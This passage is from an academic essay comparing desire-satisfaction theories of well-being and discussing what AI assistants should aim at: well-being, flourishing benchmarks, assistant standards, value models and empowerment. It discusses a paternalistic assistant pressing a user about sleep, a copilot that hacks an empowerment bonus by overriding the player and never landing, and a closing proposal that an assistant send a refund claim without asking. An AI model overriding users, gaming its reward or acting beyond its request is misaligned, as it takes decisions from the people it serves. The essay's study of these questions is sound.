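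Both cases suggest the rule that a person benefits from something only if they want it at the time they have it. The rule also matters when people change their minds. Heathwood imagines a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before. Playing rock and roll would satisfy his older desire, but it would not seem to benefit him. In another of Heathwood's examples, a man wants the trivial game of pushpin today and will want poetry from tomorrow until he dies. A permanent supply of poetry is better for him than one of pushpin, although he doesn't want poetry yet. Marta's case is similar, except that her taste for poetry would not have changed by itself.

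For sensations, Heathwood turns the rule into a definition of pleasure:

A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given moment if and only if, at that moment, the person feeling it wants that very sensation to be occurring then, for its own sake.

The phrase "for its own sake" excludes the sting of alcohol on a cut, which someone may want as a sign that the alcohol is cleaning the wound. The reference to time excludes the cereal. "This very sensation" excludes a case in which someone wishes she could smell roses without realising that she already does. She wants a smell of that kind while she is having one, but she gets no pleasure from it because her desire is not directed at the smell she has.

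A limerick is not a sensation, so the relevant account is Heathwood's parallel one of being pleased that something is so. A person is pleased in this sense when she wants something to be the case for its own sake and believes that it is. When Marta reads the lines about the landlord's bins and sees that they now rhyme, she is in favour of their rhyming. Neither account requires her to have wanted this beforehand.

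### How much of the dispute is verbal

If Sumner is right that nobody can desire what is already happening, Heathwood's definition would mean that there are no sensory pleasures. Heathwood responds with the example of a miser whose car is parked in the rain. A worrier tells the miser that he must wish the car were in the garage. The miser, who sees a free car wash, replies that he wants it right where it is. He seems to be telling the truth, and what he wants is already the case.

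Sumner could answer that the owner really wants the rain to go on washing the car, or wants the car to be clean later. But Heathwood needs only one acceptable sense of "want" in which people can want what they have, and the owner's reply is good English. He calls the dispute "more verbal than ontological", since people can clearly favour things that are happening to them, whatever we call that attitude.

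He is right about Marta. Both philosophers can agree on every fact about her. She did not look forward to the limerick, but she was in favour of it as she read it. If that attitude is a desire, step 2 of the objection is false and the theory covers the limerick. If "desire" applies only to what is still to come, step 2 stands, and we should say that well-being depends partly on some other attitude, such as enjoyment.

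Heathwood argues that the best version of the desire theory and the best version of hedonism, on which pleasure is what makes a life go well, are the same theory. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, reaches a similar position starting from pleasure. He distinguishes the sensation of pleasure from enjoyment, which is a person's response to a whole situation, and holds that enjoyment is what matters in our lives.

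One substantive disagreement is about whether we want bodily pleasures because they feel good. Heathwood says that he wanted the sensations of the massage as soon as he noticed how wonderful they were, which makes it sound as if they were wonderful before he wanted them. Sumner thinks this is the right order for bodily pleasures, because we like them for feeling good. If so, the desire comes too late to explain why the massage was good. Heathwood replies that a massage, warm sun, cold beer and the smell of baking bread have no single feeling in common. He thinks they are united by the person's wanting to be feeling them. Sumner thinks the physical pleasures do all share the quality of feeling good, which you either recognise or you don't. Settling this would decide whether desire makes the massage good or only accompanies whatever makes it good.

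### What a better-informed Marta would want

Another repair still has the desire come before the benefit but makes the desire hypothetical. On the informed-desire theory, what is good for Marta is whatever she would prefer if she vividly appreciated the facts, excluding facts about what is good. That can include the poem even before she has read it.

James Griffin's caviar example, which Heathwood quotes, shows a problem with appealing to what people would want if they were fully informed. If Griffin fully appreciated every possible object of desire, he might well want caviar. But his palate is untrained, so he would get nothing out of eating it now. Similarly, if Marta had spent a year with the poet, she might long for his unfinished drafts in the original language, but they would do her no good as she is now, tired and with a heating bill to deal with. The limerick raises a further difficulty,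 because a fully informed Marta would already know the last line and so might not want to hear it.

The usual answer is to treat the informed Marta as an adviser and count what she would want for the actual Marta. The informed Marta would pick one short poem in translation and keep the drafts for later. She could also want the limerick to surprise the actual Marta, even though she no longer finds it surprising herself.

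But an adviser may be unkind. The informed Griffin might despise his uneducated self and wish him ill, or want him to have the caviar anyway. To prevent this, Richard Arneson suggests stipulating that the adviser's only aim is the well-being of the person advised. Heathwood objects that this looks viciously circular. On this account, what is good for Marta is whatever someone who wants what is good for her would want her to have.

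The adviser can still be useful despite this circularity. A friend choosing a birthday present for Marta could sensibly ask what a well-informed person who cared about her would choose. But the friend needs some idea of what would be good for Marta to answer that question, so the adviser cannot also define what is good for her.

### Whether she has to notice

Suppose a neighbour notices that Marta's landlord is about to overcharge her and gets him to correct the bill before he sends it. Marta never finds out. Griffin thinks that if someone cheated him out of an inheritance he had never expected, he could be worse off without knowing it. By the same reasoning, the corrected bill could make Marta better off.

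Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes what seems to be the converse case, a satisfied desire that doesn't benefit the person who had it. He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit learning of it. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life better.

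The two verdicts are compatible. An inheritance would have paid for things Griffin wanted and would have noticed, whereas nothing else in Parfit's life depends on the stranger's recovery. Marta's corrected bill resembles the inheritance because it leaves her more to spend. These cases show that an unnoticed event can lead to benefits, but not that it is a benefit in itself.

Heathwood handles the case of the stranger by holding that a desire contributes to a person's well-being only while she believes it is satisfied. In this version of his view, even a false belief is enough. Forrester objects in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* that people could then improve their lives by deceiving themselves. On Heathwood's view, falsely telling Marta that her refund has arrived could be as good for her in itself as paying it, for as long as she believed it.

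Forrester sets a stricter condition, on which Marta benefits at a given time only if she wants the thing, has it, and is aware both that she has it and that she wants it. Suppose she hopes a friend will be promoted, but they fall out and she stops caring. She learns only afterwards that the promotion came through while she still cared. On Forrester's view, she never benefits. Requiring her to be aware of her own desire seems too strong, though. Someone laughing at a limerick is usually thinking about the limerick rather than about their own desires. Forrester also wants to say that a dog becomes better off when it discovers that its owner is at home, but it is doubtful that a dog is aware of having desires.

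Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, disagrees and accepts that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit. He relies on cases of unnoticed harm. In one, from Joel Feinberg, Judy gives thirty years to an institution that collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the news from her. Many people think the collapse made her life go worse. Forrester gives the reverse case, in which an author under a repressive regime smuggles out a manuscript that succeeds abroad without his knowledge, and denies that the author benefits. Readers who pity Judy will probably think the author fortunate, so neither example is likely to change anyone's mind.

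A pleasant surprise meets even the belief requirement, because the person has to notice the benefit to be surprised by it. The disagreement matters for help that stays hidden, such as the neighbour's.

### The drug that creates its own demand

Heathwood's timing rule explains how Marta can benefit from a desire she did not have beforehand, but not why creating such a desire is a good thing to do for her. Parfit describes a case in which creating a desire seems not to be a good thing to do for someone.

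Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but if you go without a dose for an hour, you will be in great pain. They will give you all the drug you need, so that will never happen. The rest of your life will stay the same.

Parfit uses this case against summative theories, which measure a life by adding up its satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the frustrated ones. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict counts for 2 a day. By this measure, the drug adds 8 to your well-being every day, or 2,920 a year, yet almost nobody would accept the offer.

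The drug case has the same structure as the massage and the poem. You had no desire for the thing, someone caused you to want it, and you then got it while you wanted it. Asking "Shall I keep it up?", as in the massage case, doesn't distinguish them either, since an addict asked this each morning would also say yes.

One response is to discount desires that people would rather not have. The addict wishes she did not want the drug, while Marta is glad to love the poet. Parfit points out that this would also discount a person's desire for her agony to stop. She would rather not have that desire, because without it she would not be in pain, so the rule implies that her agony is not bad for her. A stricter rule would count only desires that people want to have. Heathwood notes that this excludes people who never reflect on their desires, and animals that cannot. It would probably exclude the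 limerick too, because hardly anyone has a view about whether they want to want a particular joke.

Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without addiction both before and after the injection, so the drug doesn't make your life better, no matter how many mornings it satisfies your craving.

The poem is harder to classify, because Marta has no wish for a life with poetry until she has one. Parfit offers some help with a case in which he could either go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would be glad of his choice either way. He argues that we should compare the strength of the preferences he would have in each alternative. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. Marta would be mildly content without poetry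 and passionately glad to have it, so on this test the poem is good for her.

Global desires also have weaknesses. The limerick is too minor to feature in anyone's view of her life as a whole, except as part of a general liking for a life with jokes in it. And if the drug also made people glad to be addicts, the comparison that favoured poetry could favour the drug instead, even though the drug itself had caused their gladness.

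Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of wanting. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other, they want what genuinely attracts them. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a country walk but instead goes, with a sinking heart, to cheer up a depressed friend. Gosling wanted the visit more in the first sense, because he chose it, even though it did not appeal to him at all.

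Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. Parfit's addict, as described, takes her dose without enthusiasm, and Warren Quinn's imaginary man has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but no interest in hearing anything, so satisfying their urges does not benefit them. The massage, the poem and the limerick count because they appeal to the person who gets them.

Parfit does not rule out that the drug appeals to its user. If it does, Heathwood accepts that it benefits her. He argues that the example then has little in common with real addiction, which brings illness, rising doses and neglected responsibilities, and that it is closer to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that she comes to love.

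This seems the best of the three answers because it separates the drug from the massage by a difference that people can recognise in their own experience, and it does not exclude small pleasures. Some readers will still not believe that a delightful version of the drug would be good for them. That may be partly because they picture someone injecting them without asking, which would wrong them even if it made their lives better.

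### Serving desires and creating them

In 1989 Brian Barry drew a distinction between reactive and proactive views of benefit, which explains why the drug is so hard to deal with. On a reactive view, a person benefits only when she gets something she already wants. On a proactive view, she also benefits when she acquires a new desire and satisfies it. Barry modelled the distinction on a slogan from population ethics, that we should make people happy but need not make happy people. Someone with a reactive view might similarly favour satisfying the desires people have, but be indifferent to giving them new desires that they can satisfy.

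Reactive views give the right answer about the drug, and they fit the feeling that it is a kind of cheating to improve someone's life by making her want what is already available. Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do a woman a favour by painting a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. But the massage and the poem create desires, as the drug does, so a strict reactive view rejects all three unless Marta already has some broader desire that they serve, such as a wish for new interests.

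A reactive view is also hard to maintain. Once Marta loves the poet, a friend who finds her the one volume she is missing clearly benefits her. A reactive theorist who admits this has to say that the missing volume benefits her but the poem that first made her love the poet did not. The theorist could say that anyone deciding whether to create a desire should ignore it, while everyone else should count it. But then there is no single answer to whether Marta is better off for having discovered poetry.

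Newborn babies are a further problem because they have hardly any desires about their later lives, yet growing up and living well would surely benefit them. A proactive view can explain this benefit in terms of the desires they will form and satisfy.

Proactive views go wrong when new desires replace old ones. In Richard Arneson's example, an athlete with mixed prospects of Olympic success could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily achieve. Adding up satisfied desires could favour the pill, though many people would think it a sad end to his ambitions. Marta's poetry, by contrast, displaces nothing she cares about. If the poem had made her give up her friends for the library, proactive views would face the same difficulty.

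Lukas openly accepts the proactive view, on which a person can become better off by getting what she wants or by coming to want what she gets. Heathwood's treatment of the appealing drug commits him to much the same view. Their theories can count all of Marta's pleasant surprises as benefits, but they must also count some satisfied desires that look worthless.

### Which benefits each version admits

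The refund deadline is the easiest case for a desire theorist to explain, since Marta already wants her money back, and more sleep is the hardest. Heathwood argues that going to the dentist frustrates a reluctant man's desire not to go but gives him a better life overall, because so many of his later desires depend on healthy teeth. More sleep may be good for Marta in the same way. If it served none of her wants, a desire theorist would have to deny that it was good for her. Objective-list theorists, who hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, could disagree.

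| Desires that count | Refund | Poem | More sleep | Limerick | Parfit's drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those she had beforehand | Yes | Only if she wanted new interests | Only as a means to something she wanted | Only if she wanted amusement | No |
| Any she has at the time, added up | Yes | Yes | Only through later desires | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine attractions at the time, added up | Yes | Yes | Only through later attractions | Yes | Only if it appeals to her |
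| What her informed self would want for her | Yes | Probably | Only if that self would want it | Probably | Probably not |
| Global preferences | As a means | Yes, if later gladness counts | Not if she prefers a life of late nights | Only as part of a life with jokes | Not if she would rather be free of it |

The desire theory can therefore survive the objection from pleasant surprises, most easily by counting a person's attraction to something while she has it as a desire. A request to an AI assistant expresses a different kind of desire, one the user has before she gets anything. Even if all benefit consists in satisfied desires, an assistant that aims only at stated requests relies on the kind of desire that explains pleasant surprises least well.

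## The view that assistants should aim at something other than preferences

It is hard for an assistant to aim at a desire that Marta will form only when she reads a poem. Some researchers therefore propose other targets, such as her well-being, the standards of a good assistant, the values behind her preferences, or how much control she has over what happens next.

### Well-being

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that desire theories may not account for the unanticipated things that make people feel good. Heathwood's rule about timing answers this as a philosophical objection, but it gives a designer no target before the poem arrives. If the target is well-being, the assistant can send the poem because literature tends to enrich people's lives, and write the limerick because laughing is pleasant, without looking for an existing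 desire for either.

The report also describes several reasons why satisfying people's preferences may not help them flourish. People's preferences may be inconsistent, or too weak to guide anyone. Some people lack the words to say what they want. Companies also have a reason to let assistants serve short-term wishes at the expense of long-term ones, since people keep using products that please them now.

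Different parts of well-being can also conflict. Reading the landlord's letter tonight protects Marta's money but leaves her less time to sleep. The report suggests that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. Marta's assistant could say that nothing in the letter needs doing before Friday, then offer her the full translation now, or a summary now and the rest at breakfast. This might do more for her sleep than telling her to go to bed.

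The report holds that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but it does not make well-being the overall goal and takes no position on whether assistants should raise it above some baseline. The duty not to harm requires almost none of Marta's extras, since an assistant that only translates the letter has not harmed her by leaving out a poem.

Anyone who adopts the stronger goal has to measure well-being, usually through something easier to observe. Money is easy to count but often doesn't lead to satisfaction with life. Health seems a better guide, yet the report cites a study of people near the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in their reported well-being. The choice of measure also determines which extras count. The U-index, for example, measures how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. If Marta was already content when she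 read the poem, her new love of poetry would not improve her score.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, recommends following up with willing users days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers would first use the answers to evaluate assistants and, once the answers were validated, to train them. They could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and test whether repeated conversations increase regret or reliance on the assistant. A follow-up after two weeks could detect the benefit of the refund and perhaps of the second poem, but it would be too early to detect that of the year of reading. A life-satisfaction scale would probably not detect the benefit of a limerick.

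### What flourishing benchmarks measure

Existing benchmarks test whether an assistant's answers look good for people, which is more convenient than testing whether they benefit people. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents one such benchmark, commissioned by the technology company Gloo. It covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some of its 1,229 questions have correct answers, while others ask for advice about a realistic situation. Language models playing experts in each area grade the advice, and they can grade answers outside their own area, so the character judge may mark an answer about money.

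The benchmark combines scores with a geometric mean, so a low score in one area lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. An assistant that scored 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would average about 71 but have a geometric mean of about 66. Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models in 2025, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

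Grading across areas gives an assistant some reason to look beyond the question. If Marta asked how to answer her landlord about the bill, a reply that also helped her stay on good terms with him could score higher with the relationships judge. But the judges see only the reply, not whether Marta sent it, got her money or fell out with the landlord. A high score therefore shows that an assistant mentions things that are generally good for people, but not that anyone's life has improved.

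A second version of the benchmark shows how much the scores depend on the judges' idea of a good life. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions to 20 models and had the answers graded against both a pluralistic standard and a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points lower on the Christian standard, and 31 points lower for faith. One criterion gives credit for spontaneously raising relevant moral or theological considerations, such as in an answer about money. If an assistant added a thought about stewardship to a translated heating bill, a Christian tenant might welcome it, but Marta might find it strange.

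Skytland and colleagues attribute the gap to training that favours broad acceptability over deep moral reasoning. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The questions and the scoring method stayed the same while the standard changed, so the lower scores show only that the answers fit one account of flourishing less well than another.

### Paternalism and who decides

Suppose Marta has read the research on sleep, but she loves the quiet at two in the morning and would rather be tired than give it up. An assistant that aims at her well-being may still urge her to go to bed, because it ranks her health above her considered view. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises this charge of paternalism against theories that list objective goods, because somebody has to decide what goes on the list and whether it is permissible to dismiss a person's preferences as misguided.

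Defenders can reply that having an aim doesn't justify every means of pursuing it. A friend who cares about Marta's health might mention her late nights once and then drop the subject. Counting autonomy as a good gives the assistant a reason not to nag, but a large enough gain in health will outweigh it. Suppose each reminder does 3 units of harm to her autonomy and 5 units of good to her health. An assistant that weighs the two should then remind her every night. To prevent this, a designer has to treat Marta's refusal as binding, not as one more quantity to weigh. The aim of promoting well-being doesn't include that limit by itself.

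As for who writes the list, the report recommends that developers work with psychologists and affected communities, state openly which conception of well-being they use, and follow principles that people have reached through fair public deliberation. This process could settle whether assistants may bring up health with adults who haven't asked, but it is less suited to deciding whether poetry is good for Marta.

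A preferentist, someone who thinks preferences are the right target, can also reply that well-being theories themselves rely on preferences. Tyler VanderWeele, the Harvard researcher whose framework underlies the flourishing benchmark, chose his areas of flourishing partly because nearly everyone wants them. One definition that Hilliard and colleagues take from him mentions relationships "as satisfying as one would want them to be". On this reply, his list roughly summarizes what most informed people want, and when Marta differs from them, her own informed preferences are the better guide.

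VanderWeele's other test was whether people seek each good for its own sake. A well-being theorist can treat wide agreement as evidence that something is good without thinking that agreement makes it good. For most people, the two positions lead to the same advice. They can lead to different advice only for someone who understands exactly how late nights harm her and stays up anyway, and even then an assistant following either position might leave her alone.

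### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader attack, which doesn't depend on any list of goods. They identify four claims that researchers often combine, and call the result a preferentist approach to alignment:

- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function (a number for each outcome) can represent those preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
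- An AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Against the first claim, they argue that people's mistakes are systematic. The usual model in AI research allows for errors by making the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β · U(c)), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for ratings. Suppose Marta stays up late on 27 nights out of 30. Under this model, late nights are worth about 2.2 units more to her than early ones, since e^2.2 is about 9, and the three early nights are slips. But perhaps she means to go to bed at eleven, then picks up her phone and loses track of time. In that case,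 all her mistakes are in the same direction, and watching her for another month would make the assistant more confident of the wrong answer.

They also explain that people may have no settled ranking for an assistant to find, because people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, and because some goods are very hard to compare. If the assistant asks Marta whether an hour of poetry is worth more to her than an hour of sleep, she may have no answer.

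They object to expected utility partly because it doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. An assistant could be as consistent in helping Marta break the landlord's windows as in helping her get her refund. They also deny that rationality requires a complete and consistent ranking of everything. An assistant could have coherent preferences within a particular task without any about how the world as a whole should go.

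The argument against matching one person's preferences is that what a person values can change. If the poem changes what Marta values, someone has to decide how much weight to give her later preferences, and her preferences can't settle this because the earlier and later ones conflict. Aiming at her current preferences is also risky because the assistant could score well by shifting them towards things that are easy to provide.

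Combining many people's preferences causes another problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary training on comparisons from many raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose seven users in ten slightly prefer a plain translation and three would strongly prefer one with a poem. With only these two options, the plain translation wins seven to three, however much the three would have gained from the poem.

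A preferentist can accept much of this criticism and still hold that assistants should aim to satisfy preferences. They can respond to Marta's phone habit with a better model of how people make mistakes, to her missing rankings with something looser than a single utility function, and to the outvoted poetry lovers with assistants that adapt to individuals. Changes in what people value are harder to accommodate, because even perfect knowledge of Marta's preferences at every age wouldn't determine which of them the assistant should serve.

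### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants, and informs people who face hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a person's preferences, can put those values ahead of an immediate request, and lets them grow without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might dissuade Marta from writing something vindictive to her landlord.

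Standards of this kind can require help that nobody requested. Imagine Marta had taken the letter to a human translator, who noticed the refund deadline on the back but didn't mention it because Marta had asked only for a translation. Most people would think the translator had let her down, even if she never found out and left satisfied. Her satisfaction doesn't excuse the omission, because the standard concerns what a translator should do.

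The same translator could probably add a poem but wouldn't have to, and might seem presumptuous for commenting on Marta's sleep. That comment would be normal from a nurse. Li gives a similar example from hospitals, where nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. An AI assistant translates letters, discusses symptoms and tells jokes, often in the same conversation, and no profession has worked out over generations what someone in that position owes people. So the proposal is clear about the refund but doesn't settle the other three extras.

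Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't fully specify the standards, and say that the people affected should negotiate and agree on them. They suggest applying the standards through methods that developers already use, such as training a model to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. They think raters already apply such standards when they judge whether an answer is good of its kind. The assistant would still need to learn Marta's preferences, because a general standard for assistants can't determine which poem she might like.

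Here, too, a preferentist can ask where the standards get their authority. If good assistants mention deadlines because informed users would want them to, the standard is a preference about assistants in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the standards must also be acceptable to the landlord and everyone else whom assistants affect, so they can't simply be what users want. This is a good answer about vindictive letters, but it is weaker for extras that affect only Marta. Whether a good assistant writes limericks, for example, seems to depend only on what people turn out to want from their assistants.

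### Values behind preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences mix values with other signals. A preference ranking can reflect what a person cares about, but also impulse, addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, and the ranking looks the same in each case. For example, if someone puts career before relationships, we can't tell from that choice whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. A ranking also leaves out a person's reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible.

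One proposal is to use "thick models of value", structured descriptions that restrict what may count as a value without saying which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without saying what to write. In one version, a value is a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. If a user wanted "healthy living", the assistant would find out whether she cares about, say, vitality and enjoying exercise before it started trying to improve her test results.

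This could help with the poem. Suppose the assistant asks Marta about the songs she keeps returning to, and she says that she listens for lines that put into words something she had felt but couldn't express. Although she has no preference for poetry, she already has a value that poetry could serve. That gives the assistant a reason to choose this poem for her, which her record of avoiding poems couldn't provide. If she had no such value, the model could still treat her later love of poetry as an improvement that corrected an omission in what she used to care about, but only Marta could confirm that, and she would have to read the poet first.

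The case for the limerick is weaker. Edelman and colleagues want their models to separate values, such as love, responsibility and community, from other signals, including tastes. A liking for silly rhymes about bins is surely a taste. They also expect assistants to serve people's near-term goals, provided this doesn't erode their values, so the assistant may write the limerick. But their theory gives it no particular reason to do so, unless playfulness is one of Marta's values.

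The strongest evidence that such a model can work comes from a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began by wanting it to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they said they would consider things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even when their own value didn't win. This shows that people accept the procedure, but not that an assistant guided by the results would help them more. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

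Edelman and colleagues also accuse preferentists of relying on values they don't acknowledge. Some preferentists want to clean up preferences, for example by counting only informed ones or excluding choices made under the influence of addiction. But someone has to decide what full information is and which conditions disqualify a choice, and a preference ranking doesn't contain either answer. Even deciding what to ask people requires a theory of value, since the number of possible comparisons is infinite. A researcher who wants to know whether Marta values integrity must already understand that integrity has to do with keeping promises under pressure.

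The preferentist can return the accusation, because a value that Marta endorses after reflection looks much like an informed preference. Both accusations seem fair, because any workable version of either theory has to use Marta's attitudes as evidence and make assumptions about which ones to trust. In practice, thick models have the advantage of making these assumptions explicit, so Marta can inspect them and object.

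### Empowerment

Another group of researchers would avoid judging what is good for Marta, or even what she wants, by having the assistant increase her control over what happens. Empowerment is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a person in state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. The quantity I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S_T. If Marta can choose between four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero. It is also zero if the outcome is random whatever she does.

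Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. Someone wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses at the goal might wrongly open B. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. This makes empowerment attractive to anyone worried about paternalism, because the robot helps without choosing where the person goes.

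But more options need not mean more benefit. Suppose Marta can pay her heating bill only by bank transfer, and can claim the €300 refund only if the assistant drafts a form in the landlord's language. The assistant could draft the form, arrange seven more ways to pay the bill, or write the limerick.

| What the assistant adds | Outcomes she can choose between | Empowerment | What she gains |
|---|---|---|---|
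| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | Nothing |
| The refund form | 2 | 1 bit | €300 |
| Seven more ways to pay | 8 | 3 bits | Almost nothing |
| The limerick | 1 | 0 bits | A laugh |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would arrange the seven ways to pay. The limerick doesn't empower Marta, because she can do the same things after reading it as before. Many other pleasant surprises don't change what a person can do either.

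The obvious way to correct a measure that counts distinguishable outcomes is to ignore differences that don't matter, such as whether Marta pays by cheque or by card. These differences don't matter because Marta doesn't care about them, so the correction relies on her preferences. The preferentist's objection that the measure covertly depends on preferences is strongest here, because someone has to decide which outcomes to distinguish.

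### Experiments with empowerment

Du and colleagues first tested their empowerment method on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. They ran 100 trials in each condition. When the robot was given two possible goals, one of them correct, inferring the goal worked every time, and the person got there in fewer steps than with the empowerment method. When the person was in the middle of the grid and the true goal wasn't among the robot's options, inference succeeded only 55% of the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment method succeeded every time.

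They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot that couldn't see the site shared the controls. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also earned a small bonus for empowerment, which the researchers estimated from how widely the lander's possible final positions varied. People landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. Participants also found the task easier with the bonus. They reported more control on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

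When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the game and removes every other option, so a copilot rewarded heavily enough for keeping options open can score higher by never landing. Marta would have the same problem with an assistant that advised her against every commitment.

Du and colleagues' measure counts what a person could do, whether or not she ever would. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace this with effective empowerment, the information that her actions carry about the future given how she actually behaves. The assistant learns to estimate how much knowing her present action improves its predictions of later states, and it earns reward for increasing that amount. This works in larger environments. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen,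 the method scored 91 in a cramped room, against 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the cook's goals. It also came first in two other kitchens. The cook was a program trained to imitate people, and the researchers did not test the method with real people.

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment over a long horizon, β is how reliably the person picks better actions, e is the constant (about 2.718), and J is the average reward she gets. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the average is over all the goals a person might have, spread evenly across every possible state of the world, so it gives no guarantee to one person with a particular goal. The proof also assumes that she can eventually reach any state. Finally, the researchers justify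 empowerment by showing that it helps people get what they want, which is the preferentist's own standard.

Effective empowerment gives an odd result for the refund deadline. Suppose that Marta could have claimed the refund all along but didn't know about it. Telling her changes nothing on Du and colleagues' measure, because the claim was already among her possible actions. Effective empowerment can detect the change, but only if her response is hard to predict. Her choice carries 1 bit of information if half of all tenants in her position would claim once they knew, but none if all of them would, even though the note is then certain to get her €300. In that case effective empowerment assigns no value to the claim itself, though the money may give her more choices later.

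Myers and colleagues describe a similar problem on a larger scale. A couple who have a child will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. Marta's love of the poet could also look like a loss if she gives up her varied evenings to read him every night. The objective would then penalize the goals that absorb people most, though it was meant to leave their goals alone.

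Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to assistants that help people write computer code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over how the program turns out. So the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where she has a real decision to make. To train it, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was. They chose the longest continuation, of length i, for which

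−log₂ P(next i pieces of text | text so far) < η

A low threshold η makes the assistant stop early. In the main simulation, η was 0.32, so the model had to assign the whole continuation a probability of at least 80%. In the study with people, η was 4, which lowered the minimum to 6.25%.

With simulated programmers on 554 competition problems, the method did better than every alternative they tried. In a blinded study, 18 people worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One was the empowering assistant, trained with the method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the empowering assistant, a result unlikely to be due to chance. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

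The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Because it made fewer suggestions, they accepted only about 17 each from it, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues judged the result largely by asking people which assistant they preferred, and participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. The study was also small, covered only competition-style programming, and ran both assistants on a small model that is now much weaker than newer ones.

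In the heating letter example, an assistant following this version of empowerment would handle the form sensibly. It would fill in Marta's name, address and contract number, and leave her to decide whether to send the claim. It would never add the poem or the limerick, because she wasn't about to write either.

All these methods leave open whose control the assistant should increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies how help for one person can reduce the power of a bystander. A landlord whose tenant has an AI legal assistant might lose power this way. A designer who wants to protect him has to weigh his options against Marta's, and information theory doesn't determine how much each should count.

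Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that act as well as write. If a person would predictably take some action, the assistant could take it for her. On this view, if nearly every tenant in Marta's position would claim the refund, the assistant should send the claim without waiting for her, even though she asked only for a translation.

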